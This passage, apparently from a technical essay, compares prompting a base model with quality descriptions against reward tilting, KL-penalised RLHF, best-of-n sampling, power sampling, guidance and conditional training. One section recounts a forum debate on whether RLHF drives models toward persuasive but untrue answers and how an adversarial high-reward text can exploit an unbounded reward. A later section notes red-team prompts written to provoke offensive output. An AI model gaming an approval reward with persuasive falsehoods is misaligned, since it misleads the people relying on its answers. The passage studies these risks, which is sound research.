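The same prompt may also affect base and tuned models differently, since tuned models have learned to act on instructions such as "You are a lawyer". *Represented but misread* provides some evidence that tuning changes how models use information in a prompt. In its authorship test, some prompts told six base models and their tuned versions how common human and AI texts were. An ideal judge would shift its log odds by exactly the change in the stated log odds. The base models shifted theirs by less, and most of the tuned models by more. The test used stated frequencies, not claims of expertise, but it shows that the same sentence can affect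 a model differently before and after tuning.

This uncertainty applies equally to positive results. A persona that improves a tuned model's tone may not do the same for a base model.

### Whether models represent a writer's competence

Chess is useful for testing whether a model estimates a player's skill and uses the estimate, because players have numerical (Elo) ratings and a computer can judge every move. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) studied a network trained only to predict the text of chess games. A simple classifier given the network's internal state could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, and did so much better than one given the internal state of an untrained network. The researchers also report that this estimate influences which move the network selects.

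Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, examined what happens to a network's knowledge when it predicts a weak player's moves. They used Maia-2, which predicts human moves from a chess position and the players' ratings. They selected more than a million positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. On these positions, it chose the best move 14.4% of the time for players rated below 1200 and 89.4% of the time for players rated 1800 to 1999. The gap is this large partly because of how they chose the positions.

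They then tested whether Maia-2 had less information about the position when predicting weak players' moves. They used classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from its internal states. The classifiers' accuracy averaged about 96% and hardly varied with the rating. When the researchers retrained only the final layer to choose the best move, accuracy on new positions at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Most of the information needed for a good move was therefore present even when Maia-2 predicted a blunder.

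This is strong evidence that a predictor can perform below its ability because of whom it is predicting, but weaker evidence about the effect of descriptions in prompts. Maia-2 receives the player's rating through a separate input, and in training it reflected the player's results. The rating is therefore more like the medical college's address than the expert heading.

Evidence about language is less direct. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group writers with shared features into personas and use the personas to tell true statements from false ones. A model could then predict that a writer who is truthful on one subject will be truthful on another. The paper reports supporting evidence from language models and from an artificial setup.

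*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) describes a way to measure expertise using a model's internal states. The researchers averaged these states over sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." The difference is a direction in the space of internal states, and a new text's score is how far its state lies along that direction. The score could show whether an expert heading affects the model's estimate of competence. But the sentences are all people's statements about themselves, so the direction may measure claims of expertise rather than expertise itself.

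To avoid these complications, one could ask the model whether an expert wrote a text and check whether its answer fits what it writes under an expert heading. The results in *Represented but misread* suggest that this check would be hard to interpret, because a model can write in a certain way and still fail to recognise the result when asked. Classifiers could tell human texts from AI texts using the models' internal states, but the models' own answers did not separate the two and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. In a pilot test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged chat messages that included their own, and neither identified more than 14% of its own messages as AI-written.

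### Better answers without a description or a reward

Another way to get better answers from a base model is to change how a program samples from it. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the probability of each complete text to a power α and rescale:

p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ_y p(y)^α

If three answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, setting the exponent α to 4 changes them to about 87%, 11% and 2%. This method, called power sampling or sharpening, uses only the model's own probabilities and needs no reward or judgement about quality.

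*Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, explains that sharpening complete texts is different from sharpening each token. Suppose an answer can start with one of two words. One has a probability of 60% and leads to six equally likely answers, and the other has a probability of 40% and leads to a single answer. With α equal to 4, a program that sharpens only the choice of first word picks the more likely word 84% of the time. A program that sharpens complete answers picks the less likely word 98% of the time, because its single answer has a probability of 40% and the other six have only 10% each.

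A program can't list every possible text, so Karan and Du use an approximation. It starts with an ordinary sample, rewrites it from some point onwards, and keeps or rejects the new version using a rule that favours more probable texts. With this method, their base models matched and sometimes beat a leading reinforcement learning method on single attempts at reasoning problems. They take this to mean that ordinary sampling leaves much of a base model's ability unused.

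Other researchers have largely confirmed this with faster methods. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reached the same conclusion while cutting the time per prompt from 4.1 minutes to 0.36. *Power-SMC* (2026) matched or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference between the sharpened and original distributions mainly to a few points in each text where the model is very uncertain about the next token. This is another reason for caution about Lin and colleagues' 77.7%, since a few tokens can matter more than all those on which two models agree.

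If reward training only sharpened the base model, power sampling should add little to a reward-trained model. *Scalable Power Sampling* tested this on a mathematics model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same problem. Power sampling still helped, but less than it helped models without this training. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trained a model to reproduce the sharpened distribution without using any correct answers, and the model outperformed GRPO training of the same length on three mathematics tests. Applying this method after GRPO improved the model further. The two kinds of training seem to have overlapping but not identical effects.

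*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found much less benefit. It tested power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, with problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling got 33 of 240 answers right (13.75%), and ordinary sampling got 23 (9.58%). Taking the most probable token at each step gave 13.33%. On 90 earlier problems, both sampling methods scored 10.00%. Power sampling also raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and nearly doubled the share that ended in repetition.

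These results make sense if sharpening helps only when the model's most probable answers are already good. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation and adds that far simpler ways of selecting among samples give much of the same benefit. Sharpening also favours short answers, because they have fewer tokens and so tend to be more probable. Strong sharpening reduces the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct, although mild sharpening (α of 1.5) increases it.

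In the health example, suppose there are only two possible answers, the correct one and a misconception. The base model gives the correct answer 43.5% of the time, and sharpening with α equal to 4 cuts this to 26%, because the misconception is more likely. If the prompt contains the medical college's address, the base model is correct 85.8% of the time, and sharpening raises this to 99.9%. Sharpening makes the most likely answer even more likely, so it helps only if something else, such as good evidence in the prompt, has already made the correct answer the most likely one.

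### The missing comparison

The experiments show that the quality of the text in a prompt can change the quality of a base model's output, and that examples of good work are more reliable than a request for it. They don't show how a plain description of quality compares with a reward. The Codex researchers used something close to a plain description but didn't compare Codex with a reward-trained version. Lin and colleagues had reward-trained versions but combined their description with examples. The power sampling studies compared base models with reward-trained ones but didn't vary the description.

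A direct test would use one base model and questions with known answers that people often get wrong. It would give the model each question alone, with an expert heading, with a trustworthy source mark, and with a set of correct examples, then compare its answers with those of a version trained on a reward for correct answers. The researchers would also need to read the model's internal estimate of the author under each prompt. If the expert heading failed, they could then tell whether the model had ignored it or had estimated that the author was probably not an expert.

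## How a reward reweights the same text, and when that equals a prompt

Prompting and tilting by a reward both multiply the base model's probability for each text by a factor, then rescale the results to sum to one. With a prompt, the factor comes from the model's own statistics about which texts carry the description, while with a reward it comes from a score that the developers supply. When the two factors are the same for every text, the methods give the same distribution.

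### Why reward alone isn't enough

Suppose developers train a model only to maximise its average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the optimal model writes the same text every time, because any probability on a text with less than the highest reward lowers the average. If several texts tie for the highest reward, the model can divide its probability among them in any way. In the health example, a model that gave each question one memorised correct answer would score as well as any other. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse.

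Neither a better reward nor a more thorough search for good texts would prevent collapse. Even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly, most people would not want a model that can write only one thing. Korbak and colleagues cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which models trained this way became less fluent and more repetitive. They accept that someone who needs a translation may want only the best one. But the spread of a model's answers also shows how uncertain it is, and its most probable output is often poor.

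The usual remedy is the KL penalty. With p for the base model and q for the new distribution, the quantity to maximise becomes

J(q) = Σₓ q(x) · r(x) − beta · KL(q, p)

The first term is the average reward, and the second charges for moving away from the base model.

### Deriving the tilt

Writing out the KL divergence puts both terms under one sum:

J(q) = Σₓ q(x) · [r(x) − beta · log(q(x) / p(x))]

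Since r(x) equals beta · log exp(r(x)/beta), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(q) = −beta · Σₓ q(x) · log( q(x) / [p(x) · exp(r(x)/beta)] )

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities in square brackets don't sum to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a proper distribution:

q*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/beta) / Z, where Z = Σₓ p(x) · exp(r(x)/beta)

The objective is then

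J(q) = beta · log Z − beta · KL(q, q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so q*, the base model tilted by the reward, is the unique best choice. Increasing a text's reward by beta multiplies its relative probability by e, or about 2.72.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, maximise the average reward subject to a limit on the KL divergence. The solution is again a tilt with the same formula, and its strength is set so that the KL divergence reaches the limit.

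### The health question with a reward

Suppose a correct answer to the health question earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and beta is 0.5. The tilt multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(2), or about 7.39, and leaves wrong answers at 1 before rescaling. Correct answers made up 43.5% of the base model's output, so their new share is

(0.435 × 7.39) / (0.435 × 7.39 + 0.565) = 85.0%

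The reward does not take the author as an input, but it still changes authors' shares. It multiplies each author's share by the average of exp(r/beta) over that author's texts, divided by Z, which is 3.78 here.

| Author | Share before | Average factor | Share after | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 5% | 6.75 | 8.9% | 98.5% |
| Layperson | 80% | 3.56 | 75.3% | 83.1% |
| Promoter | 10% | 2.92 | 7.7% | 76.0% |
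| AI system | 5% | 6.11 | 8.1% | 96.7% |

After the tilt, the model answers correctly 85.0% of the time, and laypeople still account for three-quarters of its answers. Most of the gain comes from giving more weight to laypeople's correct answers. A stronger tilt would barely change the mix of authors. As beta approaches zero, the share of correct answers approaches 100%, but the share from laypeople approaches 73.6%, because that was their share of the correct answers before the tilt.

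Prompting with the web address of a medical college raised correctness by almost the same amount, to 85.8%, but it did so by making the author a specialist 91% of the time. Specialists were exactly as accurate as before. A prompt changes the text by selecting its author, while a tilt selects texts directly and affects the mix of authors only as a result.

This matters for any quality that the reward leaves out. Suppose a good answer should also say when to see a doctor urgently. Specialists include this warning 80% of the time, laypeople 10%, promoters 5% and AI systems 90%, whether or not the rest of the answer is correct. The base model then includes it in 17% of answers. The tilt raises that to 22%, and the college address raises it to 74%. Developers could reward the warning too, but they would have to think of it first. The prompt also brings in specialists' other habits, including any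 unwanted ones, such as jargon.

### Choosing a target and reaching it

The formula for q* defines a distribution but doesn't provide a way to draw texts from it. Korbak and colleagues treat choosing a target distribution and then approximating it as separate problems. The target may not reflect what people want, or the approximation may be inaccurate.

Exponentiating a reward is only one way to choose a target. If a chatbot must never swear, the developers can give every text with a swear word a probability of zero and rescale the rest. The chatbot then writes exactly as the base model does when it isn't swearing, so this is conditioning in the strict sense. Power sampling also reweights the base model's texts, by raising each text's probability to a power. With an exponent of 4, this is equivalent to tilting by the reward log p(x) with a beta of 1/3.

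There are two main ways to reach a target. One is to train a network towards it. Penalised reinforcement learning does this, since the final line of the derivation shows that maximising J(q) is the same as minimising the KL divergence from q*. The network may not be able to represent q* exactly, so training may only approximate it. The other way is to leave the base model unchanged and change how a program samples from it. The simplest version discards unacceptable samples and samples again.

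Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Maximising reward without matching a target leads to collapse. They say that methods that match a target without reinforcement learning, such as generative distributional control, work about as well as penalised reinforcement learning. Generative distributional control also minimises a divergence from a target, but it averages over texts from the target, whereas reinforcement learning averages over texts from the model. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) claims more broadly that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching.

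This account convincingly explains the penalty's purpose, but it doesn't explain how training finds good texts that the base model hardly ever writes. Korbak and colleagues say that their account gives little help with practical choices in training.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a popular way to use a reward without training the language model. A program draws n samples from the base model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward.

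In the health example, the best of n answers is wrong only if all n are wrong. Each answer is wrong 56.5% of the time, so the best of three is correct 82.0% of the time and the best of four 89.8%. The tilt with beta at 0.5 gives a rate between these two. If the program breaks ties at random, best-of-n is exactly a tilt here, because it raises the share of correct answers without changing the relative probabilities of texts within the correct group or the wrong group.

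With more than two levels of reward, best-of-n and tilting can produce different distributions, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the samples. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) considers three possible outputs with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Taking the best of two samples changes the probabilities to about 56%, 34% and 10%. This raises the third output's probability relative to the second's by a factor of only 1.15, although its reward is five times as high. A tilt that raised the second output's probability relative to the first's by as much as best-of-two does would raise the third's relative to the second's by a factor of nearly 38.

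For a fixed n, best-of-n isn't guaranteed to come close to the tilt. In that three-output example, it needed about 50 samples. Soft best-of-n picks one of the n samples at random, with weights that grow exponentially with the reward. Its KL divergence from the tilt shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar work out exactly when ordinary best-of-n matches the tilt, assuming that no two texts have the same reward. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a text at percentile u by n · u^(n−1). With ten samples, the factor is 10 for the best text, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median. For a tilt to give the same factors, the reward has to rise with the logarithm of the percentile. That happens when rewards have a maximum and thin out exponentially below it.

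They also prove that the match improves with length if each token depends only on a limited stretch of earlier text and the reward is a sum of local scores. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence per token between the two distributions falls to zero as the text grows. But the number of samples has to grow exponentially with length. At a budget of 0.05 nats per token, a text of 200 tokens needs about 22,000 samples.

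Researchers often state the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model as log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula can be far too high when the model has few distinct outputs. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, whatever n is, but the formula gives 3.62 nats for n = 100.

Best-of-n can also serve as a training target. *BOND* (2024) derives a formula for the best-of-n distribution and trains a model to match it, so that one sample can replace many. This is an example of the separation Korbak and colleagues recommend between the target and the method of reaching it, since only the method changes.

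### A prompt as a reward

By Bayes' rule, a prompt with description d changes the probability of a text x to

p(x | d) = p(x) · p(d | x) / p(d)

Here p(d | x) is the model's own estimate of how often a text like x carries the description. Now set the reward to

r(x) = beta · log p(d | x)

If the reward is r(x) = beta log p(d | x), then the factor exp(r(x)/beta) is p(d | x), Z is p(d), and the tilted distribution is identical to the prompted one. Every prompt is therefore equivalent to some reward. This holds for any value of beta, because the reward is proportional to beta.

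The identity gives the reward equivalent to a description. With beta at 0.5, the college address is equivalent to a reward 2.65 higher for a text that only a specialist could have written than for one that only someone else could have written. Among texts by specialists, this reward doesn't depend on correctness, because specialists use the address equally often whether they are right or wrong. Correct answers still get a higher reward on average, since specialists write more of them. The average effect is the same as a reward of 1.03 for being correct, which is why the address and the reward of 1 led to such similar results.

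The heading "An expert-written answer" gives correctness a reward of −0.03, because it mostly rewards texts that resemble a promoter's, and promoters are usually wrong.

### A reward as an event

The translation also works in the other direction if the reward has a maximum, r_max. Imagine a gatekeeper who reads each text from the base model and accepts it with probability

exp((r(x) − r_max) / beta)

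The gatekeeper always accepts texts with the maximum reward and accepts others less often the further their reward falls below it. The accepted texts follow the tilted distribution exactly. In the health example, the gatekeeper accepts every correct answer and 13.5% of wrong ones. It accepts about 51% of all answers, and 85.0% of those are correct.

Tilting is therefore the same as conditioning on acceptance. Korbak and colleagues interpret it this way in their appendix, where the reward is always zero or less and beta is 1. For example, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the tilted model is the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

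In that case the acceptance event has a meaning outside the training process, but usually it doesn't. The model has statistics about medical colleges and expert headings because both appear in documents. It has none about the gatekeeper, which exists only in the calculation and whose rule changes with beta. A heading therefore implies things about who wrote the text and why, whereas acceptance implies only that the text got through.

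If the reward has no maximum, no such event exists, because no rescaling can turn every factor into a probability of at most one.

### Imitating a prompt with a reward, and a reward with a prompt

Someone who doesn't know p(d | x) can still imitate a prompt by rewarding its exact words. Suppose a reward gives a fixed amount for each token that matches the prompt's token at the same position. As that amount grows, nearly all the probability moves to texts that contain the whole prompt. These texts all get the same reward, so their relative probabilities don't change, and the result approaches the base model's distribution over continuations of that prompt. Fine-tuning can therefore approximate any prompt in principle.

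The reward needn't be enormous. If a heading opens one text in a million, and only complete matches earn a reward, a reward of 9.2 with beta at 0.5 puts the heading on 99% of texts. The practical difficulty is training, because a program that samples from the base model would produce the heading about once in a million attempts. Typing the heading into the prompt would be much easier.

Finding a prompt that matches a given reward is harder than the reverse. To match the reward for correct answers, a prompt would need a description that appears on correct answers 7.39 times as often as on wrong ones, regardless of who wrote the answers. For example, it might appear on 1% of correct answers and 0.135% of wrong ones. A base model can use such a description only if it follows this pattern in the training data.

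In the health example, if authors use a description equally often whether they are right or wrong, putting it in the prompt can change only the mix of authors. Any number of such descriptions can at most make it certain that the author is a specialist, and specialists are right 90% of the time. A tilt with beta at 0.3 reaches 95.6% correctness, so no prompt made of these descriptions can match it.

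The limit comes from the data, not from conditioning itself. Whether an answer carried a note saying that three doctors had checked it and found no mistakes would depend on the answer as well as its author. If the web contained many such notes, and they were honest, a prompt with the note could pass 90%. Developers could also score the training text and write the scores into it. Without such notes or scores, many properties that are easy to reward, such as being free of violence throughout or containing a legal game of chess, can't be expressed as a fixed piece of text.

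### How far each method can go

Suppose the quality of texts follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We can improve the output by conditioning on quality above 2, which is true of 2.3% of texts, or by tilting by quality itself. The table also includes best-of-n, with n chosen to make its KL divergence from the base model as close as possible to that of the other methods.

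| Method | Mean quality | Standard deviation | Share below 2 | Share above 4 | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1 | 97.7% | 0.003% | 0 |
| Condition on quality above 2 | 2.37 | 0.34 | 0% | 0.14% | 3.78 nats |
| Best of 118 samples | 2.57 | 0.42 | 6.6% | 0.37% | 3.78 nats |
| Tilt, beta = 0.364 | 2.75 | 1 | 22.6% | 10.6% | 3.78 nats |

Conditioning on an event gives a KL divergence from the base model of −log of the event's probability. For a tilt, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives the KL divergence as the average reward divided by beta, minus log Z. In this example, the tilt moves the bell curve right by 1/beta without changing its shape, so the KL divergence is 1/(2 · beta²).

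The tilt has the highest mean because no other distribution with the same KL divergence from the base model can have a higher one. It raises the mean by making exceptional texts far more common, but more than a fifth of its texts still fall below 2. Conditioning ensures that none do, with the smallest possible KL divergence, so it is the better choice for someone who needs a reliable minimum rather than the highest average.

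Lowering beta strengthens the tilt further. Halving it doubles the tilt's mean quality to 5.5, a level that one base-model text in 53 million reaches, and halving it again doubles the mean again. Conditioning on quality above 2 can't be strengthened this way, because once every text is above 2, conditioning on the same fact again changes nothing. Someone can choose a more demanding event, but the same limit applies to each event. With a prompt, the plausibility ceiling also limits how much a more demanding description can do.

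This unlimited growth depends on a reward with no maximum. In the health example, even the strongest tilt can do no more than make every answer correct. Real texts have limited length, so some text always has the highest reward, and a strong enough tilt puts almost all the probability on it.

The normal example may also help explain why the average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, a pattern that Bai and colleagues found and Korbak and colleagues leave unexplained. In the example, the tilt's average quality is exactly the square root of twice its KL divergence from the base model. A model that passed through a series of ever stronger tilts would show the same pattern if its rewards were roughly normally distributed. However, a model in the middle of training may not be close to any tilt.

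### Guidance as an intermediate case

The strength of a prompt can also be adjustable. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted a technique from image generation that gives each text a probability proportional to

p(x) · p(d | x)^γ

When γ is 0, the prompt has no effect. When γ is 1, the formula gives ordinary prompting, and values above 1 strengthen the prompt's effect. By the identity above, the formula is a tilt with log p(d | x) as the reward and 1/γ as beta. The reward comes from the model's own statistics, as it does in prompting, but the user can set the strength as with any other tilt.

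In the health example, guidance raises correctness if the description is good and lowers it if the description is bad. The figures here assume that each text clearly reveals what kind of author wrote it. With the college address, setting γ to 2 raises correctness from 85.8% to 90.0%, because specialists now write nearly every answer. No value of γ can raise it above 90%, the specialists' own rate. With the expert heading, setting γ to 3 lowers correctness from 42.2% to 31.8%, because promoters now write 97% of the answers.

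The method needs no extra training. At each step, a program runs the model once with the prompt and once without it, then adjusts the log probability of each possible next token w:

log p(w) + γ · [log p(w | d) − log p(w)]

Working token by token only approximates the formula for whole texts, for the same reason that sharpening each token differs from sharpening complete answers. It also roughly doubles the computation.

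Sanchez and colleagues tested γ = 1.5 on the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA base models, and scores improved on most standard tests. On LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, above the 77.9% scored by Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. But all four LLaMA models got worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and results on two reasoning tests were inconsistent.

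Stronger guidance could hurt performance. Without guidance, a small code model solved 11.0% of programming problems on the first attempt. It solved 11.8% with γ at 1.1, but 8.6% with γ at 2. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts fell with every increase in γ, from 22.0% to 17.6%. Guidance removed some rare solutions, much as strong sharpening does.

They also tried guidance on GPT4All, a tuned chatbot, with instructions such as answering enthusiastically or sadly. Here they compared the instructed chatbot with the same chatbot under its default instructions, instead of with no prompt, and guidance exaggerated the difference between the two. With γ at 3, people judged the guided answer better at following the instruction 75% of the time. Its relevance to the user's question didn't suffer until γ reached 4.

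Guidance doesn't appear to be a substitute for tuning. It reduced the randomness of a base model's next-token predictions to about the level of the tuned version, but it mostly favoured different tokens. The tests show that guidance strengthens a prompt's effect, but they used prompts that set a task or a tone, so they don't show whether it helps with a description of quality.

### The argument about persuasive answers

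In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (December 2022), Buck Shlegeris argued that RLHF is no more dangerous than other ways of making a model useful, such as choosing a good prompt or generating 100 outputs and having another model select the best. He thought it might even be safer than prompting, because RLHF probably gets more out of a model, which would let a less capable model reach the same performance.

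A commenter, davidad, objected to comparing reinforcement learning with filtering. People tend to approve more of an impressive but invented answer than of "I don't know". But in ordinary text, well-argued answers are also true more often. He argued that filtering for approval keeps this connection between good argument and truth, while reinforcement learning pushes the model to break it and produce answers that only win approval.

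Shlegeris replied that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leads to the base distribution multiplied by a factor that favours approved answers, and that this shouldn't generally break such connections more than best-of-n does. The formula supports him, because the factor depends only on a text's reward. If the reward measures persuasiveness, two equally persuasive answers keep their relative probabilities, as they do when answers are filtered on persuasiveness. So at any given level of persuasiveness, answers are just as likely to be true under either method as under the base model. The methods can still differ in overall truthfulness, but only because they produce different proportions of answers at each level.

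Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, responded with an example in which reinforcement learning does worse. A model has three parts. Part A produces both truth and persuasiveness, part B only truth, and part C only persuasiveness. The amount each part produces is random and normally distributed, and three weights that sum to one determine how much each part contributes. Filtering for persuasive answers also selects for large contributions from A, so truth rises too. Training for the highest average persuasiveness changes the weights instead, and if C is more persuasive than A on average, all the weight goes to C.

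In an invented example, the weights for A, B and C are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, their means are 1, 1 and 1.2, and their standard deviations are all 1. The average answer has a persuasiveness of 0.88 and a truth score of 0.6. Selecting answers with a persuasiveness of 1.2 raises the average truth score to 0.76. Training the weights until the average persuasiveness is 1.2 lowers the average truth score to zero.

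An exact tilt of the same model gives 0.76, just like filtering. The bad result comes from the restriction to three weights, which prevents the model from representing the tilted distribution. Paul Christiano replied that with a KL penalty, such a mismatch can only come from a limit on what the model can represent, and that without a penalty, the result depends on the details of training. Marks had noticed the limitation himself and doubted that his example explained the failures people see in RLHF, partly because it doesn't apply to best-of-n. He still thought the example captured a real difference between the methods, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever causes high reward, while filtering responds to anything correlated with it.

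Erik Jenner gave a simpler version with two positively correlated normal quantities, X and Y. Choosing the pair with the highest X out of 1,000 usually gives a high Y as well, but changing the distribution so that X is typically that high might leave Y where it was. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 1,000 has an average X of 3.24 and an average Y of 1.62, whereas moving only the mean of X leaves the average Y at zero.

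The KL penalty discourages this change. Moving X alone to 3.24 gives a KL divergence of 7.0 nats, while a tilt that moves X to 3.24 and Y to 1.62 gives 5.3. The penalised objective is therefore higher when the correlation is kept. Jenner's concern can still apply if training stops early, the penalty is very weak or the model can't represent the tilt. He said he had become much less sure of his view after considering the formula for the tilt.

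In the same exchange, the commenter LawrenceC gave an example where an exact tilt does worse than filtering. In it, a million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence has a reward of 100,000. Filtering for rewards above 99 returns the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 draws. For a tilt to return it equally rarely, beta has to be about 21,700. At that setting, the tilt raises the odds of the best ordinary sentence relative to the worst by less than half a percent. Capping the reward at 100 solves the problem.

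Filtering is safer here because it limits how much any text's probability can increase. Keeping the top 1% of texts can't multiply any text's probability by more than 100, and best-of-n can't multiply it by more than n. A tilt has no such limit unless the reward has a maximum. LawrenceC pointed out that this kind of limit also underlies a 2015 result by Taylor, which showed that sampling from the top fraction of a trusted distribution gives the highest expected reward possible while limiting the expected harm, however harm is measured.

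Shlegeris concluded that nobody can tell which method is worse at a given level of approval without knowing how approval relates to real value. As evidence, he cited experiments by Gao and colleagues that used one reward model for training and a second as the standard of true quality. The relationship between the two scores was similar for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, though LawrenceC noted that reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model to reach the same training score. But davidad thought the experiments didn't address his worry about the gap between a person's quick approval of an answer and what a research group would conclude about it with unlimited time.

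## Models trained on text labelled with its quality

The meaning of the heading "An expert-written answer" depends on how people use it, and a reward's acceptance event doesn't appear in any document. Developers can solve both problems by adding scores to the training text. They run a scorer, such as a classifier or another language model, on every text, put the score in front as a label, and train a model on the labelled texts by ordinary next-token prediction. To get a good text, a user types the label for a high score and lets the model continue. Researchers call this method conditional training.

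The label means "the scorer rated this text highly". As with a recorded web address, a promoter can't simply write it in.

### What a label selects

Suppose the label "good" goes on every text whose score R(x) reaches a threshold t. A model that predicts the labelled data perfectly then gives

p(x | good) = p(x) / p(good) if R(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

Prompting such a model with the "good" label conditions it exactly on the label the scorer assigned. Training only on the good texts would target the same distribution, but the model would learn nothing from the other texts, which may contain useful facts and language.

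In the health example, a perfect scorer would make every answer after the label correct. A more realistic scorer might mark 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones as good, which would make 88.0% of answers after the label correct. Laypeople would still write three-quarters of the answers, as they did under the reward. But if the scorer also mistook sales copy for good answers and marked 80% of promoters' wrong answers as good, only 79.7% would be correct. More training wouldn't help, because the model would already be predicting the scorer's labels accurately.

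Labels can also reproduce a reward tilt. If developers label training texts "accepted" at random, using the gatekeeper's probabilities from the previous section, then prompting the trained model with that label gives the tilted distribution. But the developers have to choose beta before training or use a separate label for each value.

### Labels compared with filters and weights

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared five ways of using scores during a model's original training:

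- **Conditional training** puts a marker for good or bad before each sentence or line of code.
- **Filtering** drops documents with a low average score and repeats the others to make up the length.
- **Unlikelihood training** uses ordinary prediction on good segments and lowers the probability of the tokens in bad ones.
- **Reward-weighted regression** multiplies each segment's weight in training by exp(R/beta).
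- **Advantage-weighted regression** does the same after subtracting an estimate of the score to be expected at that point.

The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information, and writing Python code that follows a standard style guide. Automatic scorers labelled the training text and later judged the models' output.

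On offensive text, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. The researchers also measured each model's KL divergence from GPT-3 (or from Codex, for code) as a rough guide to general ability. On all three tasks, no other method beat conditional training on both the task score and KL divergence. Filtering usually came closest and produced the best code style, but it reduced general ability considerably on two of the tasks.

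Reward-weighted regression is the most interesting alternative because its ideal result is the training distribution tilted by the reward. In the experiment, it reduced bad output only slightly and reduced general ability significantly. The training method is probably more to blame than tilting as a target, because tilting with a very small beta would leave almost all the weight on the best-scoring segments. That is close to filtering, which did well.

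Korbak and colleagues then had InstructGPT write prompts meant to provoke bad output, building on the most successful prompts over ten rounds. The conditionally trained models did much better than the ordinary ones, by up to a factor of ten, on offensive text and personal information. However, their scores worsened with each round and showed no sign of levelling off.

Labels worked better when the model saw them throughout training. On personal information, where lower is better, the average score was 0.0013 with labels from the start, 0.0018 with labels for the last half of training and 0.0023 with labels for only the last tenth. The researchers suggest that learning good behaviour from the start is easier than unlearning bad behaviour.

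The experiments don't show whether labels beat RLHF. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out because its results weren't competitive with the other ways of fine-tuning. It may have done worse because reinforcement learning was hard to get working on such small models.

### Web addresses as labels

A web address is easier to obtain as a label than a score, because the people who collect the pages already have it. Hubinger and colleagues had proposed such labels as a remedy for misread prompts. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested them at a realistic scale. For the first 90% of training, each document was preceded by its domain, such as en.wikipedia.org. For the last 10%, the domain was left out so that the model would also work without one.

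A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests after 160 billion tokens of this training. Ordinary training gave 55.7% with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. A model that kept the addresses through the final stage, instead of dropping them, scored only 50.3% when the test questions came without them.

Gao and colleagues next put addresses in the prompts. They invented a suitable one for each test, such as factquizmaster.com for a test of general knowledge, and didn't try out alternatives. The average rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the same addresses barely affected the ordinary model (55.7% to 55.8%). Real addresses had larger effects when the prompt contained no worked examples:

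| Address in the prompt | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| boards.4chan.org, a forum known for offensive posts | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| www.factmonster.com, a trivia site | 60.9% | 52.4% |

Starting from en.wikipedia.org also made the text less toxic, and the effect was larger for the model trained with addresses than for the ordinary model.

These results support the earlier argument that a source mark can be a better prompt than a claim of expertise, but the invented addresses complicate it. No training document came from factquizmaster.com, so the model can't have learned from examples what that address means. It had to infer what such a site would publish from the words in the name, much as it infers what follows a heading.

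The meaning of the addresses did not matter during training. Replacing each domain with a random string left the average at 56.7%. The benefit seems to come from showing the model which documents come from the same site. However, a random string would help someone writing a prompt only if they knew which site it stood for.

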